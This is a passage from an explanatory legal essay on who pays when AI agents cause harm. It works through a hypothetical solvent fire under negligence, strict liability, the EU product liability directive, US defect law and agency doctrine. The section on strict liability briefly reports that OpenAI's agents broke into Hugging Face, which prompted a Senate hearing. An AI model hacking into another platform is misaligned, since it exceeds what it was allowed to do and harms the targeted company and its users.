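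That last argument is close to the one AB 316 bans. A vendor cannot argue that "the agent acted on its own", but it can still present evidence that the agent had never done this in 50,000 tests, which bears on foreseeability. In Matthias's terms, the statute stops firms from using lost control as an excuse in itself, but lets them argue that they could not have known. The driver still has to prove the same elements from the same logs.

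There may also be a loophole for chains. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines AI as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. A simple catalogue lookup probably doesn't do that, and the catalogue firm did not develop, modify or use the purchasing agent. On a literal reading, the firm may still argue that the vendor's agent caused the fire autonomously. A court would probably treat this as another argument about an intervening act, and the argument would be no stronger than before.

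### Liability without carelessness

Strict liability would relieve the driver of proving breach. At a US Senate subcommittee hearing on September 30, 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged lawmakers to consider it for AI agents that cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The hearing took place after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, described the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it." *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Ohm thought existing negligence and product-liability claims might cover some incidents involving AI agents, but expected "a lot of confusing case law" without a clearer statute.

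The common law has imposed strict liability for some dangers since the nineteenth century. Under *Rylands v Fletcher*, a landowner who brings something dangerous onto his land for an unusual use may have to pay if it escapes and does damage. The keeper of a wild animal is liable for the harm it does, while the owner of a domestic animal is generally liable only if she was at fault or knew the animal was dangerous. Solicitors Journal describes a suggestion that a limited, predictable AI tool is like a domestic animal and a highly autonomous agent with broad permissions is more like a wild one.

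The comparison is less helpful for the purchasing agent, which would be harmless if it bought only paper clips and became dangerous because the buyer let it choose chemicals for a heated bath. A rule based on the harm, like Ohm's, would not require classifying the agent. Such a rule would cover the driver's burns but not the customer's loss of 30,000 euros.

Under Ohm's rule, the driver would still have to prove cause, and legislators would have to decide which firm pays. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has drafted a model state law that makes developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. This law would not help the driver, because a fire that injures one man is not a catastrophe. The institute's separate proposal on product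 liability would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable, with each party's share based on its contribution.

The usual objection to strict liability is that it would discourage useful technology and treat careful firms like careless ones. The Institute for Law & AI replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This is mostly right, because a careful firm has fewer accidents and so pays less, and it can pass the remaining cost on to customers if they value the product enough. But many benefits go to people who don't pay for the product, such as patients who recover sooner because a hospital's agent found a drug in time. If a firm must pay for all the harm but can't charge for all the benefit, some worthwhile agents could be kept off the market.

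Under a negligence rule, a vendor that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, however many agents it runs. The rule therefore gives it no reason to consider whether running more agents is worth the added risk.

Bankruptcy weakens both rules. Suppose a firm with assets of 5 million euros has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing 500 million euros of harm. The expected harm is 500,000 euros a year, but the firm can lose only its 5 million, so its expected loss is 5,000. It would save money by not spending 50,000 on a precaution that removes the danger, even though the precaution would spare others far more than that in expected harm. Strict liability therefore needs compulsory insurance or a similar guarantee if it is to influence small firms that could cause very large losses.

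Some critics would give tort law (the law of civil wrongs, which includes negligence) a smaller role. A contributor to Hyperdimensional, an AI policy newsletter, argues that contracts can deal with some harms to third parties, but concedes that they don't cover others, including catastrophes. The buyer's contract could have required the vendor to run the data-sheet check, which would have protected the driver without his knowledge. It didn't, so he still needs a remedy of his own.

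### The drafts in Congress

The Trump administration favours existing law. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, think existing liability laws would work better than new safety rules. A federal policy framework summarized by The Fulcrum also warns Congress against open-ended liability that could produce excessive lawsuits. But existing law works as a safety policy only if firms can tell in advance what it requires, and courts have so far given them very little guidance on AI agents.

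Several members of Congress want to make it clearer. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The bill would not apply to an accident like the solvent fire.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act is closer to the driver's problem. A press release carried by Targeted News Service gives its full name as the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act. Trahan released it on October 7, 2026 as a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before formally introducing a bill. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that it is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when their agents cause harm. The driver is such a third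 party, but he would still need ordinary negligence law to sue the buyer, which deployed the agent and bore half the fault.

The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) is mainly about government safety tests for the most advanced models. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19, 2026 and a discussion draft on December 2. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) summarizes the draft's liability clause as holding developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Jacobs describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", so stricter state laws would remain in force (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill was still a draft on December 4, and most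 of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Going by that summary, whether the clause applies would depend largely on what counts as an action "against" someone. Breaking into another company's computers clearly qualifies. The solvent order may not, because the purchasing agent bought a product from a willing seller and had no dealings with the man the solvent injured. Even if the clause applied, the liable developer would presumably be the lab, which could neither see nor stop the order.

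## Product liability for AI systems and their components

The driver may have an easier claim if he argues that the product was defective rather than that someone was careless. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm that a defective product causes, even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts developed the rule in the mid-twentieth century for goods such as power tools, and the European Economic Community adopted its own version in 1985.

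Product liability can close part of the gap that negligence leaves. Suppose the vendor had tested its agent on 50,000 orders and never seen it skip a data sheet. A court might find that the vendor had been careful and reject the driver's negligence claim. In a product liability case, the testing matters much less because the agent still bought a dangerous liquid without checking it. The usual justification is that a manufacturer profits from the product, knows it best and can spread the cost of accidents over its prices, whether or not it was at fault.

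A product can cause harm without being defective, as a kitchen knife does when it cuts someone. To decide whether a product is defective, courts need a standard for how safe it should be, and applying that standard can bring back questions about reasonable care.

### What the European directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. (The original date was 9 December, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved it a day earlier.) Older products stay under the 1985 rules, and lawyers disagreed about whether those rules covered software. Suppose the vendor launched its purchasing agent after 8 December 2026.

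The directive covers software whether it runs on the customer's computers or as a cloud service, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software supplied non-commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software. A vendor that used a university's free model in its product could therefore be liable for the model's defects even if the university was not.

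A manufacturer is also liable for defective components within its control, and so is the component's maker. Components include "related services", digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions, such as the traffic data in a navigation system. These rules would affect the five firms in the solvent case quite differently.

| Firm | Likely position under the directive | Best argument against liability |
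|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Manufacturer of the purchasing agent | The agent was safe with the optional check switched on |
| Lab | Maker of a component, the model | Any defect came from the vendor's design |
| Catalogue firm | Provider of a related service | An outdated entry is information, which is not a product |
| Supplier | Manufacturer of the solvent | The liquid was safe for the uses its data sheet described |
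| Buyer | Not liable as a mere user | None needed |

The lab's warning to its customers helped it against a negligence claim but helps less against a product liability claim, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. However, a component maker is not liable if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product, and the lab can argue that this one is, because the vendor could have run the data-sheet check outside the model.

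The catalogue firm's best precedent is *Krone* (2021), in which a reader was hurt after a newspaper column said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. But traffic data are also information, and the directive counts a continuous supply of them as a related service. The driver probably has the stronger argument here, because the purchasing agent couldn't find substitutes without the lookup tool, which the vendor had chosen and contracted for.

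The directive's main weakness for agent chains is that the list omits the buyer. A deployer becomes a manufacturer if it develops an agent for its own use, or substantially modifies someone else's and puts it into service. A business that assembles an agent from a template might qualify, though it is unclear how much assembly is enough. A business that only types an instruction and keeps a default setting almost certainly does not. The driver can sue the buyer only under other law, such as negligence.

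Firms liable under the directive for the same harm are jointly and severally liable, and a third party's carelessness doesn't reduce what they owe the victim. If the vendor is insolvent and the catalogue service was defective, the catalogue firm could owe the driver all 60,000 euros, even if the buyer was most at fault. It could then try to recover some of that from the buyer under national law. No contract among the firms can limit the driver's claim.

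### How safe an agent should be

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this by the expectations of the public, and consider foreseeable use, some foreseeable misuse, and any ability the product has to keep learning. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This is nearly the opposite of Matthias's conclusion about learning machines, though the directive concerns compensation, not blame.

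It's less obvious what the public may expect of a purchasing agent. Suppose human clerks order an unsuitable chemical once in 5,000 orders and the agent does so once in 10,000. The vendor would say its agent is safer than the clerks it replaced. The driver would compare it with the same agent running a cheap compulsory check. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so his comparison isn't conclusive, but it is persuasive because the vendor already offered that check in the agent's settings.

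### Disclosure and presumptions

The driver still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But once he has shown that his claim is plausible, the court must require the vendor to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can also make the vendor compile the evidence in a form the driver can understand. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned, such as a bottle that explodes in normal use, or if it breached a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm he suffered. If the defect is proven and the damage is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

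Sometimes proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for example because the driver would have to explain the inner workings of a neural network. The driver then needs to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions.

The directive does not define "likely" as a numerical probability. In the example of the rerun purchases, the probability that the order depended on the outdated catalogue entry was 37 percent, too low for a negligence claim. The directive's preamble contrasts likelihood with the "high degree of probability" that national courts often demand, so "likely" may mean just over 50 percent. That threshold would help claimants in countries with a demanding standard, but not a driver whose probability of causation is 37 percent. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*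 (2026), a law firm's survey, reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold than "excessive" difficulty, which may conflict with the EU text.

The disclosure rule has two gaps that matter in an agent chain. It applies only to defendants, so a driver who sues only the vendor can't use it to get the supplier's log. And a missing log supports a presumption of defect only if the law required the product to keep a log, so a vendor that records little may be better off than one that records everything.

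### Updates and undiscoverable defects

Manufacturers could traditionally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software, a related service or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can still send updates has that control. The vendor therefore couldn't use the defence, even though the catalogue entry went out of date months after the buyer installed the agent. The same would be true if the lab replaced its model with a version that skipped more data sheets. A vendor has a better defence if it offers a safety update and the customer fails to install it, though most cloud vendors install updates themselves.

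Another defence, known as the development risk defence, protects a manufacturer if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect. It leaves open much of the gap that remains in Matthias's argument. If an agent harms someone in a way that nobody could have anticipated, the victim may be unable to recover damages under either negligence or product liability. Countries can remove the defence in some circumstances. The law firm Covington (2025), in a post updated in August 2026, lists nine countries that have chosen to keep it, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft continues to exclude it.

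The vendor could not use this defence, since its own tests had revealed the fault. The case is harder if a vendor knew its agent was unpredictable but had never seen this particular mistake, because it might argue that the mistake was undiscoverable. The defect is probably better described as the lack of a safeguard against unpredictable orders, and anyone could have discovered that the safeguard was missing. Otherwise the defence would give the most protection to vendors of unpredictable products, which is contrary to the plain purpose of the preamble.

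### Losses the directive leaves out

The directive compensates only natural persons. It covers the driver's burns and lost wages, and his pain if national law allows damages for it. An insurer that has already paid him can take over his claim. The directive does not cover the buyer's loss of 200,000 euros, both because the buyer is a company and because it used the plant only for business. Nor does it cover the purely financial loss of the buyer's customer.

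The directive protects data even less than objects, because it excludes data with any professional use. A self-employed decorator could claim for damage to a van that she also uses as the family car, but not for an agent's deletion of her only copy of a spreadsheet that she used for both work and household bills. Many mistakes by business agents will therefore still fall under contract and negligence law.

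The AI Liability Directive would have helped with some of these negligence claims. Both companies and individuals could have relied on it, for any damage that national law compensated. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The buyer's claim for its plant and the driver's claim against the buyer therefore depend on national rules of proof, which vary across 27 countries.

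Claimants mainly lost a common procedure when the proposal was withdrawn. The proposal would not have made deployers liable without fault. A purchasing agent for solvents probably isn't a high-risk system, so the disclosure rules would not have covered it. Courts would have presumed causation for such an agent only if it was excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant would still have had to establish fault.

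### Which countries are ready

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will miss the deadline. By late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with drafts, and found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed a law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026) in the Austrian blog *Neue Produkthaftung*. Austria had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill in November that would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026).

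A delay in passing the national law matters because a directive doesn't normally give one private party a direct claim against another. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured driver would have to rely on the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as that law's wording permits. The driver might also have a claim against the state for the delay.

### American tests, and whether software is a product

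Courts in most American states recognize three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as a cracked bottle does. It has a design defect if the design itself is unsafe, and a warning defect if users lack information they need. To judge a design, some courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Others compare risks and benefits, usually by asking whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. California allows either test. Under its risk-benefit test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

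AI agents fit these categories badly. An agent that misreads one data sheet in 10,000 resembles a bottling plant that occasionally produces a cracked bottle, which is defective however careful the plant was. But every customer has the same software, and no copy departs from the design, so a court would probably treat the error as a design defect. The driver would then usually need to propose a better design, which is easy when the vendor sells a check as an option but much harder when nobody knows how to make the model more reliable. In such cases, product liability under the risk-benefit test is close to negligence.

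American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people fell seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide, and a federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass, and suggested that software might also count as a product. A catalogue entry that a program reads to choose a chemical seems closer to the charts than to the book.

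A federal court in Florida applied similar reasoning to an AI service in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. By that reasoning, a purchasing agent is a product for a claim that its design was faulty because it lacked a data-sheet check.

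Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had participated substantially in integrating its models into the app. A lab that only sells access to a standard model has a stronger defense against such a claim. The ruling decided only that the claims could proceed, and no jury tested them, because Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with both companies in January 2026. Other developers have since faced similar claims. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide alleged that ChatGPT's design and warnings were defective. The AI LEAD Act would settle whether AI systems are products by classifying them as products.

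American law is more favorable than EU law to a business like the buyer. Companies can generally recover for damage to property other than the defective product itself, so the buyer could claim for damage to its plant. The buyer's own fault would reduce the award. If a jury put the buyer's share of fault at 50 percent, the 200,000 euros would fall to 100,000, and the buyer's contract with the vendor might reduce it further.

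### A jury divides the fault

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided responsibility between a person and the maker of an automated system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

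Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who was overriding the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The claimants accepted that he was at fault, but argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had done too little to keep them attentive. In August 2025 the jury found the design and the warnings defective.

| | McGee | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fault | 67% | 33% |
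| Share of about $129 million in compensation | about $86 million | about $43 million |
| Punitive damages | none | $200 million |

Tesla therefore owed about $243 million. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said it would appeal.

The verdict is good evidence that a user's distraction doesn't automatically free the manufacturer from liability. It is weaker evidence of how the next jury will decide, because two California juries had cleared Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023 and juries have no formula for setting a share of fault such as 33 percent. The case also involved one driver and one manufacturer, whereas a jury in the solvent case would have to divide fault among five firms, most of which never dealt with the victim.

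The percentages mattered because Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share. Under the EU directive, McGee's carelessness would not have reduced Tesla's liability to the victims. Tesla could have owed the whole $129 million and then sought a contribution from him. EU product liability law does not provide for punitive damages, however. Evidence was a problem here too. Tesla said it could not find important crash data, which the claimants' expert recovered from the car's computer.

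### When two sound products do harm together

Two products can each work as designed and still cause an accident together. In a variant of the solvent case, both agents have passed all their makers' tests, and the purchasing agent does read the supplier's data sheet. The sales agent, built for American customers, sends the flash point as 59 and puts the unit, degrees Fahrenheit, in a separate field. The purchasing agent ignores that field, compares 59 with the usual solvent's 45 °C, and rates the new liquid as safer, although 59 °F is only 15 °C.

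Under the directive, a court assessing a product must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. A purchasing agent is built to deal with other firms' systems, and confusion over units is a well-known mistake. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program supplied figures in pound-force seconds to another that expected newton-seconds. An agent that accepts a number without its unit is therefore probably defective, and its tests were too narrow to reveal the defect. The sales agent is easier to defend because it labelled the unit correctly. In many accidents that seem to involve only sound products, at least one product will turn out to have been unsafe to use with the systems it was bound to encounter.

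Some combinations are harder to anticipate. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two booksellers on Amazon offering a textbook on flies for millions of dollars. One seller's program apparently set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other set its price at about 1.2706 times the first's. Each rule makes sense against an ordinary competitor, but together they raised the price by about 27 percent each round (0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268), until it passed $23 million. Nobody was hurt, and a price cap would have stopped the increase. But when a new kind of loop first harms someone, it may turn out that neither product was defective.

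For most goods, one company is responsible for how the components work together. A carmaker has to make sure that the brakes work with the tyres, whoever supplied them. An agent chain may have no such company. The vendor doesn't make the supplier's sales agent a component of its own product merely by allowing the two agents to connect, and the same is true in reverse, so neither firm manufactured the pair. The buyer brought the agents together, but as a user it is outside the directive.

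American courts have faced a version of this problem with asbestos. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the Supreme Court of California held that companies that made pumps and valves for warships were generally not liable for asbestos in other firms' parts. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), a maritime case, the US Supreme Court was more generous to sailors. It required a manufacturer to warn of a danger if its product needs another part to work, the manufacturer has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to think users will realize this. A purchasing agent can't buy anything without another firm's catalogue or sales system, so *DeVries* is a fairly close comparison. But the rule requires only a warning, and a general warning about dangerous combinations would do little to help the driver.

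A legislature could instead treat a business that connects agents from different firms as the manufacturer of the combination. The buyer would then be liable for the driver's burns without proof of carelessness. This seems fair, since the buyer chose the arrangement and could insure against the risk. The rule would be harsher on a small firm that cannot test the other firm's agent.

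## When an AI agent's act counts as a firm's act

The supplier still wants its 3,800 euros for the solvent. The buyer could refuse to pay on the grounds that none of its employees agreed to buy this solvent, and the purchasing manager had agreed only to an equivalent product. Whether the refusal would succeed depends on when the law treats an AI agent's act as its deployer's own. The answer also matters to the injured driver, since firms often have to pay for their employees' mistakes even when they chose and supervised those employees well.

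### Why software is not a legal agent

Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, a person becomes a principal's legal agent when both agree that the person will act on the principal's behalf and under its control. Software can't agree in this sense, owe the principal loyalty, or pay damages if it does the job badly. A comment in the Restatement therefore classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated.

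*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, reports that the lawyers who contributed to it also agreed that AI agents are not legal persons. They briefly considered whether agency law could still help, for example because a deployer had authorized what its agent did, but chose to focus on contract and negligence.

Courts can attribute an AI agent's act to a firm in two ways. They can treat the agent as the firm's instrument, so that an order it sends is the firm's order, just as a letter from the firm's printer is the firm's letter. Or they can reason by analogy, asking what would follow if a human employee had done the same thing.

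| Rule | What it requires of a human | If an AI agent exceeds its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | She reasonably believes, from what the principal has told her, that it wants her to do this | Usually absent, though a court would have to ask how a reasonable person would have read the instructions |
| Apparent authority | An outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that she may do this | Present if the deployer let the AI agent make such deals and the outsider had no reason to suspect a limit |
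| Vicarious liability | She is an employee and commits a tort in the course of her work | Absent on the usual rule, because software owes no duties and so cannot commit a tort |

Suppose a clerk who may spend up to 5,000 euros orders 8,000 euros' worth of solvent. She lacks actual authority, but the supplier doesn't know her limit and her employer has paid for orders above that limit before. She therefore has apparent authority, and the contract binds her employer, which can discipline her afterwards. If an AI agent had placed the order, the employer could complain only to the agent's vendor.

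Courts reach the same result faster under the instrument approach, because a tool has no authority to exceed. But the approach seems to put no limit on which orders count as the firm's. If an agent told to buy solvent orders a racehorse, the order still came from the firm's tool. If a purchasing clerk had placed that order, the seller would have doubted her authority, and the lack of apparent authority would have protected her employer. Courts that treat the agent as a tool have to find that protection elsewhere, usually in the law of mistake.

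The two approaches differ most over injuries to strangers. An employer can be vicariously liable even for an act it has forbidden. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), an English bus company had to pay when its driver pulled across a rival's bus, although it had told its drivers not to. If a clerk at the buyer had carelessly ordered the wrong solvent, the injured driver would have had to prove only her carelessness. Because an AI agent placed the order, he has to prove instead that the buyer itself, or one of its human employees, was careless.

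A firm that replaces a clerk with an AI agent may therefore reduce its liability without making anyone safer. According to Solicitors Journal, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view in its July 2026 statement is that vicarious liability is difficult to apply directly to AI systems, though an employer may still be liable for a human employee's use of AI at work. The driver could rely on the employer's liability for its employee if the purchasing manager wrote the standing instruction carelessly.

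A court could close the gap by asking whether a competent clerk would have read the data sheet, and making the buyer liable if so. This would be fair to the driver, and the buyer benefits from the agent's work much as it would from a clerk's. But it would make deployers strictly liable whenever their software does worse than a competent person, even if it does better on average. A legislature is probably better placed than a court to make such a large change to the law.

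### Air Canada and its chatbot

The best-known decision on a firm's responsibility for its software concerns a chatbot that only gave advice. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that he could travel first and apply for the discount within 90 days of buying his ticket. The reply linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets, applied for the discount and was refused.

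In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline denied that it was liable for information from its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. With interest and fees, the airline had to pay C$812.02. (AB 316 now rules out a similar defence in California.)

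The case is well known but has limited value as a precedent, because British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decides small claims and its rulings don't bind courts. Rivers found Air Canada liable because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a more careful airline might have won. He did not hold that a firm must honour whatever its chatbot promises.

The supplier in the solvent case is in a similar position to Air Canada, because its sales agent confirmed that the liquid was suitable for degreasing metal but attached a safety data sheet that qualified this. The supplier has a better excuse, though, because the confirmation was true of some uses, and a business that heats solvents can reasonably be expected to read the sheet, whereas few grieving passengers would study an airline's fare rules.

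### Whose knowledge counts when machines trade

*Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, is closer to the solvent contract because programs made the deals on their own. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it by algorithm. In April 2017 Quoine's platform lost access to outside prices because the company had failed to update security credentials. B2C2's program fell back on a price its programmer had set in advance and sold ether for 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

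Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake. Under the doctrine of unilateral mistake, one party's error can undo a contract if the other party knew about it. No person at B2C2 knew about these trades at the time, so the court had to decide whose knowledge mattered. Most of the judges looked to the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the program. He had not known of any mistake, so the trades stood. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew what had happened could only have seen the price as a gross error.

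B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that it always did the same thing given the same inputs, so it makes sense to ask what its programmer had in mind. It is much less clear whose thinking matters for the purchasing agent. The lab's staff trained the model without any thought of solvents, the vendor's engineers wrote the program around it, and the buyer's manager wrote the instruction. IMDA notes that an AI agent may make choices that none of these people contemplated, and that a firm might then use this to avoid responsibility.

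Suppose the supplier's sales agent misplaces a decimal point and offers the solvent for 3.80 euros, and the purchasing agent accepts. Under the majority's approach, the supplier is probably bound by the price, since nobody on the buyer's side had planned for such an offer. Under Mance's approach, it is not bound, because any reasonable purchaser would have noticed the mistake. His approach gives the fairer result here but makes the outcome less predictable, since the parties would have to wait for a judge to decide what was commercially reasonable.

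If the purchasing agent's log contains the words "this price looks like an error" just before the agent accepts, the log comes close to proving knowledge. But IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning is not a direct record of how it reached a decision. A court could avoid speculating about what the model knew by treating the log as a document in the buyer's possession. On that view, the buyer had a warning in its files and had designed a process in which no one would read it.

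The supplier's data sheet raises the same problem. If a human clerk had received it, the law would normally have treated her employer as knowing its contents, if they were relevant to her job. American electronic transactions rules partly solve this for software, since a message can count as received even if no individual is aware of it. Receipt is less than knowledge, but it is probably enough to stop the buyer from complaining that the supplier hid the flash point. Otherwise a firm could claim ignorance of bad news by having software open its post. Receipt should not be enough to show that somebody at the buyer knew of the danger and freely went ahead, a finding that would free the catalogue firm from liability for its outdated entry.

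### Does the solvent contract bind the buyer?

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, adopted by every US state except New York, provides that two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or the terms. It defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds without an individual's review. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 contains a similar rule, but requires that the program's action be legally attributable to the person whom the contract would bind. Neither statute makes the program a legal agent, and the official comments to the 1999 Act describe it as a tool.

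Congress and the states thus settled whether the purchasing agent could make a contract, but left whether this contract was the buyer's to be decided under general law. Under the instrument approach, the contract was clearly the buyer's, because the buyer had set up the agent to place orders of this size without approval.

Treating the agent like an employee gives the same result in more steps. A clerk with this instruction would have had actual authority to buy the liquid if she reasonably believed it was equivalent. She could cite the catalogue's figure of 46 °C, but the correct figure was in her inbox, so her belief was arguably unreasonable. The supplier could then rely on apparent authority if the buyer had honoured the agent's earlier orders or had introduced the agent to suppliers as its purchasing system. The supplier didn't know about the instruction and had no reason to think the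 agent was exceeding it.

Apparent authority depends on what the outsider believed, which complicates this case because a sales agent represented the outsider, the supplier. A court would have to consider either what the supplier's staff assumed when they set up the sales agent or what a reasonable seller would have believed on seeing the order. Both tests favour the supplier, because it was not unusual for a manufacturer to order 3,800 euros' worth of degreaser.

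The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024, partly to simplify such questions. It has no force in a country until that country enacts it. The model law lets the parties agree in advance how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action counts as that of the person who uses the system for that purpose. The vendor runs the purchasing agent, but the buyer uses it to buy solvent, so the order counts as the buyer's.

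Under UNCITRAL's text, a party also can't rely on another party's automated action if that other party could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew or should have known this. The rule would release the buyer from the racehorse purchase and the supplier from the price of 3.80 euros. It would not release the buyer from the solvent order, because the buyer had allowed substitutes and so could have expected an unsuitable one, and the supplier had no reason to suspect a problem.

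The result is much the same under the ordinary law of mistake. The supplier's staff did not know that the buyer heated its bath, and even a reasonable seller who reviewed the whole exchange would have seen a normal sale. The contract probably binds the buyer under either approach in *Quoine*.

A contract may help the buyer recover its 200,000-euro loss, because the supplier would owe it goods that meet the contract's requirements. Many sales laws, including the UN convention on international sales, require goods to be fit for a particular purpose that the buyer made known to the seller, unless the buyer did not rely on the seller's judgment or could not reasonably do so. Who bears most of the loss could therefore depend on one sentence from the purchasing agent that no person wrote or read. A general question about "degreasing metal" would not have revealed the danger. If the agent had mentioned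 a bath at 30 °C, the sales agent's confirmation would have been false, and the buyer would have a much stronger claim.

IMDA suggests that firms could agree on a right to cancel. In its example, people review an agent's purchases once a week, and the contract lets the company reverse any purchase within that week. This would work well for an overpriced order, but the solvent might catch fire before the weekly review.

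### A vendor as the employers' legal agent

A company that runs software can be a legal agent, even though the software itself can't. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through a screening platform run by Workday, a business-software company. Every application was rejected, often within minutes. Chang recounts in *Algorithm as Agent* that Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 without naming any of the employers as defendants. His claim depends on American discrimination law, which defines an employer to include "any agent" of an employer.

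In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in Northern California, dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency but allowed the claims that it was the employers' agent, according to the law firm Seyfarth. She found that the software, as Mobley described it, took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way". In her view, the law doesn't distinguish between delegating hiring to an automated system and delegating it to a person. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims concern disparate impact, where a practice harms one group more than others even if nobody intended it, so Mobley doesn't have to prove a state of mind.

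Control is the difficult element, because a legal agent acts under the principal's control and the employers couldn't see how Workday's software ranked applicants. Chang replies that a principal needs only the right to control, whether or not it uses that right. A lawyer is a client's agent even though the client doesn't direct the lawyer's professional judgment. Employers can switch off features, audit results, overrule individual rejections or end the contract.

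On its own, this argument covers too much, because almost every customer can change the software's settings or cancel. Chang therefore also limits it to vendors whose software significantly influences the decision. This would exclude a company that only stores applications in a database. The limit is sensible, but it will be hard to apply to products that rank candidates and leave the final choice to a recruiter.

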